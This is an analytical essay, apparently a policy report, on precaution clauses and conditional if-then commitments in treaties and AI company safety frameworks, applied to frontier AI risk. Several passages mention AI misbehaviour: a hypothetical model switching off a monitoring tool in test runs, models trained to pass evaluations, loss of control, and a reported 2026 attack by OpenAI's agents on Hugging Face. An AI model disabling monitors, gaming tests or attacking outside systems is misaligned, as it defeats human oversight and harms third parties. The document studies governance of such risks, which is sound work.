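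In 2011 the same court's Seabed Disputes Chamber gave an advisory opinion on mining the deep ocean floor. It held that a state that sponsors a mining company must take precautions when evidence about a possible harm is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The duty was binding because the seabed authority's mining regulations had incorporated Principle 15. This standard is easier to meet than the one in *Japan – Apples*, and it requires a state to act rather than just allowing it to.

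These duties bind only the states that accept them. The United States has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law.

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice treated precaution as part of the care every state must take to avoid serious harm to the environment beyond its borders. Someone could use this to argue that a state owes similar care when it lets companies build dangerous AI. But the opinion isn't binding and concerns environmental harm. The court could also rely on the IPCC's reports, which the participating governments broadly accepted, and AI has no comparable body of agreed evidence.

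### Whether the clauses changed what states did

Governments agreed on precaution clauses while they still disagreed about the science. They concluded the SPS Agreement in 1994, during the hormone dispute, and the Cartagena Protocol while the European Community was refusing to approve new genetically modified crops. The dispute over radioactive waste was also unresolved in 1983. All three cases therefore pass the first of the three tests.

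The SPS Agreement limited what governments could do, and Article 5.7 relaxed those limits under certain conditions. Japan gave up two measures because it could not meet those conditions. The agreement restricted governments that wanted to be cautious, and Article 5.7 did not require anyone to stop producing a risk. An AI agreement modelled on the SPS Agreement could make precautions harder to keep.

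The Cartagena Protocol restrained exporters that joined, such as Brazil, but the United States, Canada and Argentina stayed out. Its effects are clearer in importing countries, where precaution could also do harm. In 2002, before the Protocol came into force, Zambia refused American food aid containing modified maize during a severe food shortage. Kenya, a party to the Protocol, banned modified food imports in 2012 after a French study reported tumours in rats. The journal retracted the study a year later, but the government kept the ban until October 2022, when a drought made food scarce. A requirement to review the ban might have forced the government to reconsider sooner.

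The rules against dumping waste at sea did the most to restrain the states causing the risk, since Britain and others gave up a cheap way to dispose of it. But they could store the waste on land instead, and few countries had been dumping it. A country that stopped developing advanced AI would have no easy substitute.

The rules on dumping at sea were also the ones that most clearly grew stronger. The 1983 suspension became a binding ban in 1993, and the 1996 Protocol extended the same caution to almost all waste. The experts' review had not settled the scientific dispute, but the suspension gave governments time to find other ways to dispose of their waste, and the Soviet revelations added pressure. The parties to the Cartagena Protocol added liability rules in 2010, without the main exporters that had stayed out of the treaty. WTO members have not changed Article 5.7 since 1994.

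### What a clause on AI would have to specify

Negotiators of an AI precaution clause would first have to decide which states it binds. Article 5.7 of the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health and the Cartagena Protocol let a country refuse an import. That would help a government worried about a foreign chatbot, but not one worried about a system escaping from a laboratory abroad. For catastrophic risk, the clause would have to bind the states where developers work, as the rules on dumping waste at sea and seabed mining do, and those states have the most to lose from it.

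Precaution clauses also apply at different levels of evidence. Suppose a model switches off a monitoring tool in a few test runs, and nobody can estimate how likely it is to do so outside the laboratory. Under the seabed standard, the state would have to take precautions because there are plausible indications of a risk. Under *Japan – Apples*, it could act provisionally only if there was too little evidence for an adequate risk assessment. Cyberattacks might fail that test because there is already plenty of evidence about them, while loss of control would probably pass. A government could therefore lose its right to act provisionally as research improved, even if the findings were not reassuring. To prevent this, an AI clause should cover serious disagreement between qualified experts as well as missing evidence.

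Article 5.7 requires the regulating government to seek missing evidence, but on AI the developer usually holds that evidence. A government told to review its precaution could fail the third condition just because a company would not let it test the model. The Cartagena Protocol's rule for seeds would suit AI better because the importing country can require the exporter to carry out and pay for the risk assessment. An AI clause could require the developer to give access to the model, and keep the precaution in place for as long as the developer refused.

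The clause should also set a date for review. A "reasonable period" was less than four years for Japan, but the European Union's provisional ban on five hormones has lasted more than twenty. Both are too long for a technology that changes as fast as AI. A review after six months would make more sense, and the parties would have to decide what happens if it is inconclusive. If the restriction then lapses, the developer gains from delay. If it continues, a government might use it to keep a competitor's product off the market indefinitely.

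Someone must also judge whether a government has met these conditions. The United States blocked new appointments to the WTO's court for this, the Appellate Body, which has lacked the members to hear appeals since December 2019. Choosing experts for AI cases would also be difficult. If a tribunal appointed people who had worked on the *International AI Safety Report* or for the UN panel, a government that rejected those assessments could raise the same objection the European Union raised in 2008.

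Even a good precaution clause might fail if it conflicts with other treaties. A country that blocked foreign AI products could face a complaint under the WTO's rules on technical standards or services, which have no equivalent of Article 5.7. The country could plead national security, but a tribunal might not take account of an AI treaty that the complaining country had not joined. Some trade agreements, including the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada, also limit a government's power to demand a program's source code as a condition of allowing its sale. The AI agreement would have to state which treaty prevails in a conflict, and the main AI exporters would have to join it.

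No binding international agreement on AI seems to contain a precaution clause. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, requires each party to assess whether it needs to ban uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention does not specify how much evidence is enough to justify a ban.

The European Union's AI Act shifts the burden of proof to developers in one respect. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than a stated amount of computation, and a developer that disagrees has to argue otherwise. The usual result is extra duties to test and report, and the developer can still sell the model.

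The introductory recitals of the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the AI Act mention the precautionary principle. Companies that sign the code recognise the principle's importance for systemic risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess, and agree that trends in AI development matter when identifying such risks. The recitals set no deadline, require no particular measure and bind no government.

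## Commitments that take effect when agreed evidence appears

Governments could decide in advance what evidence would require action and what each of them would do if it appeared. Such a promise is called a conditional commitment, or if-then commitment, and the condition that activates it is called the trigger. Governments that rely on a precaution clause, by contrast, act first and argue afterwards about whether they had enough evidence.

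Other arrangements also contain an "if", and people often cite them as precedents for conditional commitments.

| Arrangement | What sets it off | What follows | Historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional commitment | Agreed evidence about the world | A measure the parties have already specified | Catch limits for southern bluefin tuna |
| Review clause | A date | A discussion, which may change nothing | The whaling moratorium |
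| Matching offer | Another party's promise | A larger promise in return | The EU's offer on emissions |
| Escape or withdrawal right | An event, often judged by the party that wants release | That party drops some or all of its duties | The 1936 naval treaty |
| Snapback | A party's breach | Earlier penalties return | UN sanctions on Iran |

Matching offers could help governments that all believe in the danger but don't trust each other to act. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments (Track 2)* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes that countries make binding climate pledges that depend on one another's, because most pledges under the Paris Agreement are unconditional and leave room for free-riding. Matching offers don't resolve disagreement about the danger, since a government that doubts it has little reason to match another's pledge.

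A condition can also loosen a rule. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an agreement in which states start with a limit on the computing power used to train AI and raise it when a "relaxation condition" holds. Whether a condition loosens or tightens a rule determines who bears the burden while the evidence is missing.

### Why disagreement can help

Suppose two states are considering a pause in AI development. Each would lose 10 by pausing, but if the danger is real, the pause would spare each a loss of 1,000. State A puts the probability of danger at 20% and State B puts it at 0.5%. A values an unconditional pause at 200 − 10 = 190. B values it at 5 − 10 = −5 and refuses.

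Now suppose researchers have a test. If the danger is real, the test gives an alarm 80% of the time. If there is no danger, it gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The states promise to pause only after an alarm. From B's point of view:

- The chance of a true alarm is 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.4%, which makes the promise worth 0.004 × 1,000 = 4.
- The chance of a false alarm is 0.995 × 0.05, or about 5%.
- The chance of any alarm is therefore about 5.4%, and the expected cost is 0.054 × 10 = 0.54.

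B gains about 3.5. A expects an alarm 20% of the time and gains 160 − 2 = 158. Both want to sign, although neither has persuaded the other. B thinks it will probably never have to pause, so it expects to lose little by promising to. A thinks the danger may well be real, and expects the test to detect it if it is.

B also has to want to keep the promise. An alarm is 16 times as likely when the danger is real as when it isn't (80% against 5%), so it multiplies B's odds of danger by 16 and raises B's probability from 0.5% to about 7.4%. At that probability, B expects to gain 74 from a pause and lose only 10. If the false alarm rate were 50%, an alarm would barely raise B's probability, and B would break its promise.

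| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of an unconditional pause | +190 | −5 |
| Value of a conditional pause, 5% false alarms | +158 | +3.5 |
| Belief in the danger after an alarm | 80% | 7.4% |
| Value of a conditional pause, 50% false alarms | +154 | −1 |
| Belief in the danger after an alarm | 29% | 0.8% |

B stops gaining from the promise when the false alarm rate reaches about 40%, which is also the rate at which it would stop complying. The two thresholds match because, in this model, B gains from signing only if an alarm would change its mind.

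A promise from B is useful even if an alarm would persuade it to pause anyway, because a pause in one country may achieve nothing if the other carries on, and neither could arrange inspections at short notice. A promise also makes it harder for B to decide after the alarm that the test never meant much.

The test lowers the minimum probability of danger at which a state would sign from 1% to about 0.06%, so some states that are more sceptical could join. A state that starts at one in a million would raise its estimate to only 16 in a million after an alarm and would still refuse to pause. A could pay that state to take part. The expected payment is only about 0.5, but A would have to pay the full 10 after an alarm, because the other state would otherwise leave the agreement at that point.

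A gives something up too. It would have gained 32 more from the unconditional pause, because the test misses a fifth of real dangers.

### What the example takes for granted

Both states accept the same figures for the test. If A thought false alarms were rare and B thought they were common, their disagreement about the danger would become a disagreement about the test, which might be easier to resolve. Researchers can estimate the false alarm rate by running the test on systems that everyone accepts are harmless, but they cannot measure how often it detects a danger of extinction because they have no confirmed cases to try it on. According to Finke, the conditions that are easiest to verify, such as the end of a fixed period, tend to be the least accurate guides to the risk.

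The evidence also has to arrive before the harm. If half of the true alarms came too late to help, the arrangement would be worth 78 to A instead of 158, and about 1.5 to B instead of 3.5. Both would still sign, but A would lose half the protection it expected.

The example also assumes that nobody can rig the result. A pause would cost AI companies money, so they would have a reason to train their models to pass. State A, the more worried one, would have a reason to make them fail. Even after a clean result it puts the danger at 5%, which is high enough for it to want a pause, so it would gain from a false alarm that it caused itself. Finke expects both sides to attempt manipulation when states are deciding whether to lift a limit. Companies would try to meet the condition whether or not that served its purpose, and opponents of lifting the limit could stage incidents to keep it in place.

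Compliance is probably the weakest assumption. In the example, B keeps its promise as long as its loss from the pause is less than about 74. The loss could easily be greater if the alarm came just as B was about to overtake A, or if B suspected that A would continue in secret. A government that signed because a pause seemed remote may also have done nothing to prepare its companies or voters for one. Its signature is therefore weak evidence that it would pause when the alarm came.

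### What treaties usually contain

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos has studied how states build flexibility into agreements, using random samples from the United Nations Treaty Series. Her data are therefore a useful check on conclusions drawn from a few famous treaties. In a 2005 article, she found that states were more likely to limit an agreement's duration when they were uncertain about its consequences. Her book *The Continent of International Law* (2016), based on 234 agreements, argues more generally that states choose such provisions to fit the problems they face. If she is right, it is normal for governments to plan for surprises, and an AI agreement that did so would not look half-hearted.

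Finke, using a 2010 article by Koremenos and Allison Nau that analysed 86 agreements, puts four months' notice of withdrawal at the 28th percentile, so most of the notice periods were longer. But a limited duration or a right to leave only lets a state reconsider or escape, so these findings are not evidence that states often promise to do more when a danger becomes clearer.

Finke's survey of well-known arms and environmental treaties found none that specified criteria for ending the whole treaty. Several arms treaties let a state leave if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, citing the threat of missile attacks by terrorists or rogue states. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other parties still do not recognise the withdrawal. States seem to have usually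 reserved the right to judge such events themselves.

### The 1936 naval treaty

Britain, France and the United States signed a naval treaty in London in March 1936 that limited battleships to 35,000 tons. Japan had walked out of the negotiations, so the three needed some protection against a rival that was not bound by the treaty.

One trigger in the 1936 London Naval Treaty was automatic. The treaty limited battleships' guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any party to the earlier Washington treaty failed to accept the 14-inch limit by 1 April 1937 (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*). Japan did not accept it, so the limit rose. The condition left little to argue about because everyone could see whether Japan had agreed by the deadline.

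The tonnage limit had a more difficult trigger, known as the escalator clause. Under Article 25, which the National Library of New Zealand reproduces, a party could exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty authorised, built or acquired an oversized ship. The party had to give notice, explain its reasons and consult the others for three months. If they reached no agreement, each could do what it thought its security required.

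In early 1938 the three governments asked Japan about reports that it was building such ships. Japan refused to provide the information and, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, saw "no logical reasoning" in treating its silence as proof. The US Secretary of State, Cordell Hull, privately conceded part of the point, writing in *500.A15A5 Construction/127* (1938), a telegram to London, that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of an oversized ship. He preferred to rely on Article 26, which let a party change its building programme for the year if it judged that new circumstances affected its security. In a later telegram, *500.A15A5 Construction/133*, he accepted Article 25 and proposed a justification that didn't require proof, which was that Japan's refusal left the parties "no alternative" but to accept the reports.

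The reports were right. Japan had laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, four months before Hull's first telegram.

The parties then disagreed about how to respond. France declined to invoke the clause unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, while the United States wanted no upper limit at all. On 30 June, Britain, France and the United States settled on a limit of 45,000 tons. The First Lord of the Admiralty said Britain had wanted a lower limit and would not exceed 40,000 tons for the time being, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938). In September 1939 Britain went to war with Germany and suspended its obligations altogether, according to the US Department of State (1939).

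The escalator clause let states agree while they were still unsure what Japan would do, and the consultations may have preserved a limit when there would otherwise have been none. But each party decided for itself whether the trigger had been met, and invoking the clause released the parties from a restraint. The US government readily acted on incomplete evidence when this allowed it to build the ships it wanted, but it would probably have demanded better proof before giving them up. The clause's treatment of secrecy is the part most worth copying, because the clause can be triggered even when a state refuses to answer.

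### The EU's offer on emissions

In 2007 European leaders promised to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020. EUbusiness reports that they also offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries made comparable commitments and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately.

The EU had to judge whether other countries' pledges were "comparable" or "adequate". It repeated its offer of a 30% cut after the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009, where the other major industrialised powers had not reciprocated, according to Terra Daily's *EU cools rhetoric on deeper unilateral emissions cuts*. By then a 30% cut had become much cheaper. Bellona (2010), an environmental organisation, reports that the European Commission put its cost at €81 billion in 2020, not much more than the €70 billion it had estimated two years earlier for a 20%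 cut. Germany, Poland and Italy still opposed moving to 30%. In late 2011 the EU's lead climate negotiator ruled out relaxing the conditions, according to Eco-Business' *EU 30 pct CO2 cut still on offer for climate talks*.

The EU kept its 20% target. Carbon Brief's *How ambitious is the EU’s offer to the Paris climate change talks?* reports that the EU explicitly rejected a conditional target as a bargaining tool for the 2015 Paris talks.

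The offer may have been too small to persuade other countries, since an extra ten percentage points in Europe would have given the United States or China little reason to rebuild their energy systems. The condition also gave reluctant EU members a respectable reason to do nothing more, even after the cost of doing so had fallen. Some experimental evidence suggests that such offers do not win over foreign publics either. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* reports three experiments in ten major emitting countries, in which only unconditional pledges increased support abroad for more ambitious policy.

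The 30% offer never restrained anyone, so it fails the second of the three tests. We can learn little from this failure about triggers based on evidence, because the offer's trigger depended entirely on what other governments chose to promise.

### The return of sanctions on Iran

Under the nuclear deal of 2015, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. Western governments feared that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions. Resolution 2231 therefore allowed any state in the deal to notify the Council of "significant non-performance", and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, so Britain, France and the United States could each restore the sanctions alone.

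The arrangement depended on which states counted as part of the deal. The United States left in 2018, and Iran began exceeding the limits the following year. The United States tried to restore the sanctions in 2020, but they did not return. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members opposed the attempt, most of them arguing that a country that had left the deal could no longer use its provisions.

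Britain, France and Germany, which had stayed in the deal, gave notice in August 2025. By then, international inspectors had reported that Iran held more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, well above the deal's limit of 3.67%. The Council failed to pass a resolution keeping the sanctions lifted, so they returned in late September.

Iran, Russia and China called the step invalid. They argued that the three European governments had themselves failed to honour the deal and had not followed its procedure for settling disputes. Iran also ended an arrangement for renewed inspections that it had made with the International Atomic Energy Agency earlier that month.

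Hardly anyone disputed how much uranium Iran had, so better measurements would not have prevented the quarrel over who was entitled to trigger the sanctions. Reversing the vote did stop a veto from blocking them, and an AI agreement could use the same device. But no Security Council vote could make China, which buys most of Iran's exported oil, enforce sanctions it regarded as void.

### The whaling moratorium

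In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to set catch limits for commercial whaling at zero from the 1985–86 season. Its scientists disagreed about how many whales remained and what catch would be safe. The Commission also committed to assess the effects of the decision by 1990 and consider setting other limits.

By the early 1990s the scientists had developed a formula for calculating safe catches from survey counts and past catch records, and had tested it in simulations under many assumptions about the whales. In 1993 the chairman of the scientific committee resigned because the Commission would not adopt it. The Commission accepted the formula a year later but would not use it until members had agreed on rules for inspection, which they never did, and the limits stayed at zero.

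Setting new limits requires a three-quarters majority, which let governments opposed to whaling block any change. Many of them objected to killing whales regardless of how many there were. They had supported the moratorium alongside governments that were worried only about numbers, in the way Sunstein describes, but no whale count would have satisfied them. Their position was much like State A's after a clean test result.

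Norway, which had formally objected to the moratorium, resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan did the same after leaving the Commission in 2019. The moratorium does well on the first two tests because it restrained a real industry during a scientific dispute. But it did not lead to a stronger agreement, and its history gives a sceptical government good reason to distrust promises to reconsider a ban once evidence comes in. Such a government would be safer with a ban that lapses on a fixed date unless the parties renew it.

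### Catch rules for southern bluefin tuna

The countries that fish for southern bluefin tuna put the whale scientists' technique into effect. The 1999 court case between Japan, Australia and New Zealand had not settled their dispute over the stock. Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues (2010), in *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna*, write that the countries' Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) struggled for almost a decade to agree on a total catch because of uncertainty about the stock.

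In 2002 the commission began to develop a management procedure, a rule agreed in advance that turns monitoring data into a catch limit. The CCSBT explains that its scientists built a set of computer models covering the range of plausible views about the stock, then tested candidate rules in those models. They looked for a rule that would work acceptably whether the optimists or the pessimists turned out to be right, without first deciding between them. Hillary, Preece and colleagues (2015), in *A scientific alternative to moratoria for rebuilding depleted international tuna stocks*, call this the first time an internationally managed tuna stock had a comprehensively evaluated procedure.

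The work took nine years. It was seriously set back in 2006, when reviews indicated that Japanese boats had for years caught far more than they reported, which cast doubt on some of the data the rule would need. The commission eventually agreed to cut the catch if members delayed much longer. According to CCSBT's *Adoption of a Management Procedure*, if members had not finalised a procedure by 2012, the total catch would have fallen to between 5,000 and 6,000 tonnes unless they decided otherwise on the basis of a new assessment. The 2011 limit was 9,449 tonnes, according to The Fish Site's *Quota for southern bluefin tuna increases*. Members adopted a rule in 2011.

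The present version dates from 2019 and uses the boats' catch rates, an estimate of the number of two-year-old fish from a genetic tagging programme, and an estimate of the breeding stock based on how often sampled fish are closely related. Fleets have less influence over the genetic data than over their own logbooks. Every three years the rule gives a new catch limit, which cannot differ from the previous one by more than 3,000 tonnes. Scientists still assess the stock separately, but the rule does not use that assessment, so members can argue about it without renegotiating the limit.

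CCSBT's *Bali Procedure (2011-2020)* puts the breeding stock at about 5% of its original size in 2010 and about 20% in 2020. The latest assessment, discussed at the CCSBT's October 2026 meeting, gives 28%, with a range of 21% to 37%. At that meeting, members raised the limit for 2027 to 2029 to 23,647 tonnes, the largest increase the rule allows, even though their scientists had found that one input, the 2025 catch rate, was high enough to count as "exceptional circumstances", which the procedure handles through a separate review. The argument has since moved to how countries divide the total, which Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025) describes as the contentious part.

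This is the only one of the five cases that is strictly a conditional commitment, and the only one that passes the first and third tests without much argument. Members agreed on the rule during a scientific dispute, and later replaced it with one that had a more ambitious target for the stock. The second test is harder to judge. The limits keep boats from catching fish they could sell, but members accepted their most painful cut in 2009, before they had a rule. So far the rule has only held the limit steady or raised it, so nobody knows whether members would comply if it required them to catch much less.

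A formula also suits tuna unusually well because fresh data arrive every year, the catch limit moves in small steps, and members can correct a mistake three years later. A pause in AI development would be one large step, and governments would have to take it based on a test that had probably never given a correct warning before.

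## Conditional commitments on AI by companies and states

AI companies have made conditional commitments about their own models since 2023. Some of those models have now met the conditions or come close, so there is a short record of how well companies keep such commitments. Researchers have also drafted treaties that would bind states in a similar way, but no government has adopted one.

### How an if-then commitment works

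Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments and later joined Anthropic, explained it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has a certain dangerous capability, its developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay the model if they aren't ready.

His main example is chemical and biological weapons. The capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is reached when a model could give a malicious novice a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10%) of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. In a follow-up that December, Karnofsky (2024) discussed tripwires for other dangers.

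Testers then have to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. Ideally, they would have novices try to make the weapon, some with the model's help and some without, but nobody can responsibly run that experiment. They could set laboratory tasks with harmless substitutes instead, but in 2024 most just asked the model questions. A model that answers badly probably can't replace an expert, but a model may answer well and still be unable to guide a novice through months of laboratory work. Because these tests are easier than the real task, Karnofsky suggests that safeguards take effect when a model gets close to the threshold.

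In his example, the safeguards must reliably stop determined users from getting the advice and make it highly unlikely that terrorists obtain the model's weights. A developer that cannot ensure both should not release the model or even keep a copy.

Finally, someone has to judge the results. In the early frameworks the company did this itself, sometimes with a role for its board or outside auditors. Karnofsky saw this as a trial period that might lead to regulation in about two years. He did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities.

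### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies jointly made conditional commitments at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework had to state when a risk would be intolerable and what the company would do then. In the extreme case, companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They set their own thresholds for intolerable risk, with input from their home governments "as appropriate".

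By February 2025, 20 companies had joined, up from the original 16, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). In December 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 published frameworks in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The eight signatories missing from its list included the French company Mistral AI and Zhipu, the only Chinese company among the original 16. The condition was clear, since anyone could check whether a company had published a framework, but companies faced little consequence for missing the deadline because the commitments carried no penalty.

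Governments also fell short of their own commitment. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports that 27 countries agreed at Seoul to develop shared thresholds for severe AI risks, including the risk of AI helping people with biological and chemical weapons. The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 contained no such thresholds.

### What happened near the thresholds

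Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied each capability level to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. If the safeguards fell behind, Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", in the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

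In May 2025 Anthropic activated its third level of safeguards, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers, even though it couldn't tell whether its models had crossed the threshold for these safeguards. Anthropic (2026) explains that the models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not strong evidence that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

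This is the clearest case of a trigger changing what a company did. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would convince other companies and governments of the danger, but it mostly didn't. Anthropic was itself uncertain, which made its public case weak.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. It gave three reasons: ambiguous thresholds, a political climate that favoured competitiveness over safety, and the possibility that one company could not build the higher-level safeguards alone. For example, a RAND report found that protecting model weights against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition". The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would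 set the pace.

The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to follow the stricter measures only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It has therefore replaced part of a conditional commitment with an offer to match other developers.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that requirements changed "when inconvenient". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new policy, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. That is a fair defence against the charge of bad faith, but it also means the pledge was weaker than it sounded. By its own account, Anthropic gave up the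 pledge before facing the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while others carried on.

OpenAI's framework has a "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, which roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Under the original 2023 rules, as described in the Carnegie Endowment paper, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored "high" or below. In 2025, OpenAI replaced those scores with its own judgement of whether its safeguards were sufficient.

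On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. Eleven days later, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework and had introduced monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%.

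OpenAI identified Astra as its first model at the Critical level in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. It began releasing the model two days later, starting with a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists a separate product for cybersecurity work, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November.

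The threshold seems to have delayed some work and limited the release, although the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face also pushed the company to be more careful. But OpenAI was rewriting the rules as its model approached their highest level, and it decided for itself whether the new safeguards were enough.

| Promise | What the company did | What happened to the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: stronger safeguards at its third level | Added them in May 2025, while unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold | Still promises protections at least as strong |
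| Anthropic: pause if safeguards fall behind | Withdrew the pledge before having to pause alone | Dropped it in February 2026 |
| OpenAI: special controls at the Critical cyber level | Paused some internal work, then restricted Astra's cyber capabilities | Began rewriting the framework in August 2026 |

Companies have been more willing to keep promises that let them continue selling a model with extra safeguards than promises to stop. The frameworks have also had some effect on the law, and Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require them from developers of the most advanced models. These rules can stop a company from abandoning its framework altogether, but publishing a framework requires much less of a company than pausing does.

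### Two draft treaties

Unlike a company, a state can bind every developer on its territory. If the United States and China both did so, Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge would largely disappear.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty with two triggers. If a developer trains a model with more than a set amount of computation, government AI safety institutes test the model at intervals during development, and auditors check the developer's security and management. If the institutes find that the model poses an unacceptable risk, the state responsible must ensure that development stops until the risk is acceptable. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and would need both the United States and China to take part.

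The treaty leaves the computing threshold for the institutes to set. Earlier proposals ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. A reader of *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty (linkpost TIME)* (2024), an essay promoting the treaty, objected that it claimed to have a solution but left the crucial details for the institutes to work out later.

The proposal is also unclear about doubtful cases. It says the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but it requires a pause only if they determine that the model does. Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that many models would fall between these two standards. Negotiators would have to choose one, because the choice determines whether a model is paused when experts disagree about its risk.

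*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits that would apply from the start. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The agreement would also restrict research into better AI algorithms and ban anyone from keeping more than 16 leading AI chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

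Scher and colleagues reject waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear. Once a dangerous system exists, governments also have to control its use, which is more intrusive than controlling its training. A commenter on the website LessWrong made a similar objection to the essay promoting the conditional treaty, asking whether it meant "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop when you get there".

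This is a good argument for governments that already think the danger is large, but sceptical governments would have to accept limits they consider unnecessary. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the United States nor China is worried enough to sign today, and propose building up to the agreement in stages. The conditions they suggest for lifting the limits include an established consensus that methods for controlling superintelligence work. Expert disagreement would then keep the limits in place, possibly for decades, and a government that remembered the whaling moratorium might refuse to sign for that reason.

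### When to relax the limits

Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have agreed to limit training computation. Since the treaties he surveyed lack exit criteria, he proposes four criteria for judging possible conditions:

- Accuracy: does the condition show whether the risk has really fallen?
- Verifiability: can the parties tell whether someone has met it?
- Preservation of sovereignty: can a government still leave if its view of AI changes?
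- Precedent: has a similar condition worked in earlier agreements?

No condition does well on all four. His ratings for some of them are:

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period ends | Low | High | Medium | High |
| No serious AI incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Safety research and public preparedness improve enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

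An accurate condition requires the parties to agree on why the limit exists. Suppose that, after four years, researchers can show that advanced models stay under human control but can help people design pathogens. A government that signed because it feared loss of control would want to relax the limit, while one that feared biological weapons would want to keep it. Governments can therefore adopt a measure without sharing reasons for it, but may later be unable to agree on whether it has achieved its purpose. Appointing a council of experts would not solve this because, as Finke points out, governments might weigh the risks differently from the council or want to be more or less cautious.

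Finke recommends a five-year limit. Meanwhile, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The parties would have to approve these conditions. If they could not agree, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A state could leave earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken about that long, so the other parties would have time to respond if an outsider was catching up.

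Finke's plan is partly based on the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed governments to research before they agreed on any cuts. Under Finke's plan, however, the limits would apply while the research continues. Sceptical governments might like the fixed end date, but it gives them little reason to compromise, because a government that wanted the limits to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension.

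Finke ranks accuracy first because he assumes that governments already take AI as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s. He also argues that the other three criteria matter less to governments that strongly believe in the danger. For governments that still disagree, those criteria should matter more, and a simple time limit looks better than his ranking suggests.

### Difficulties particular to AI

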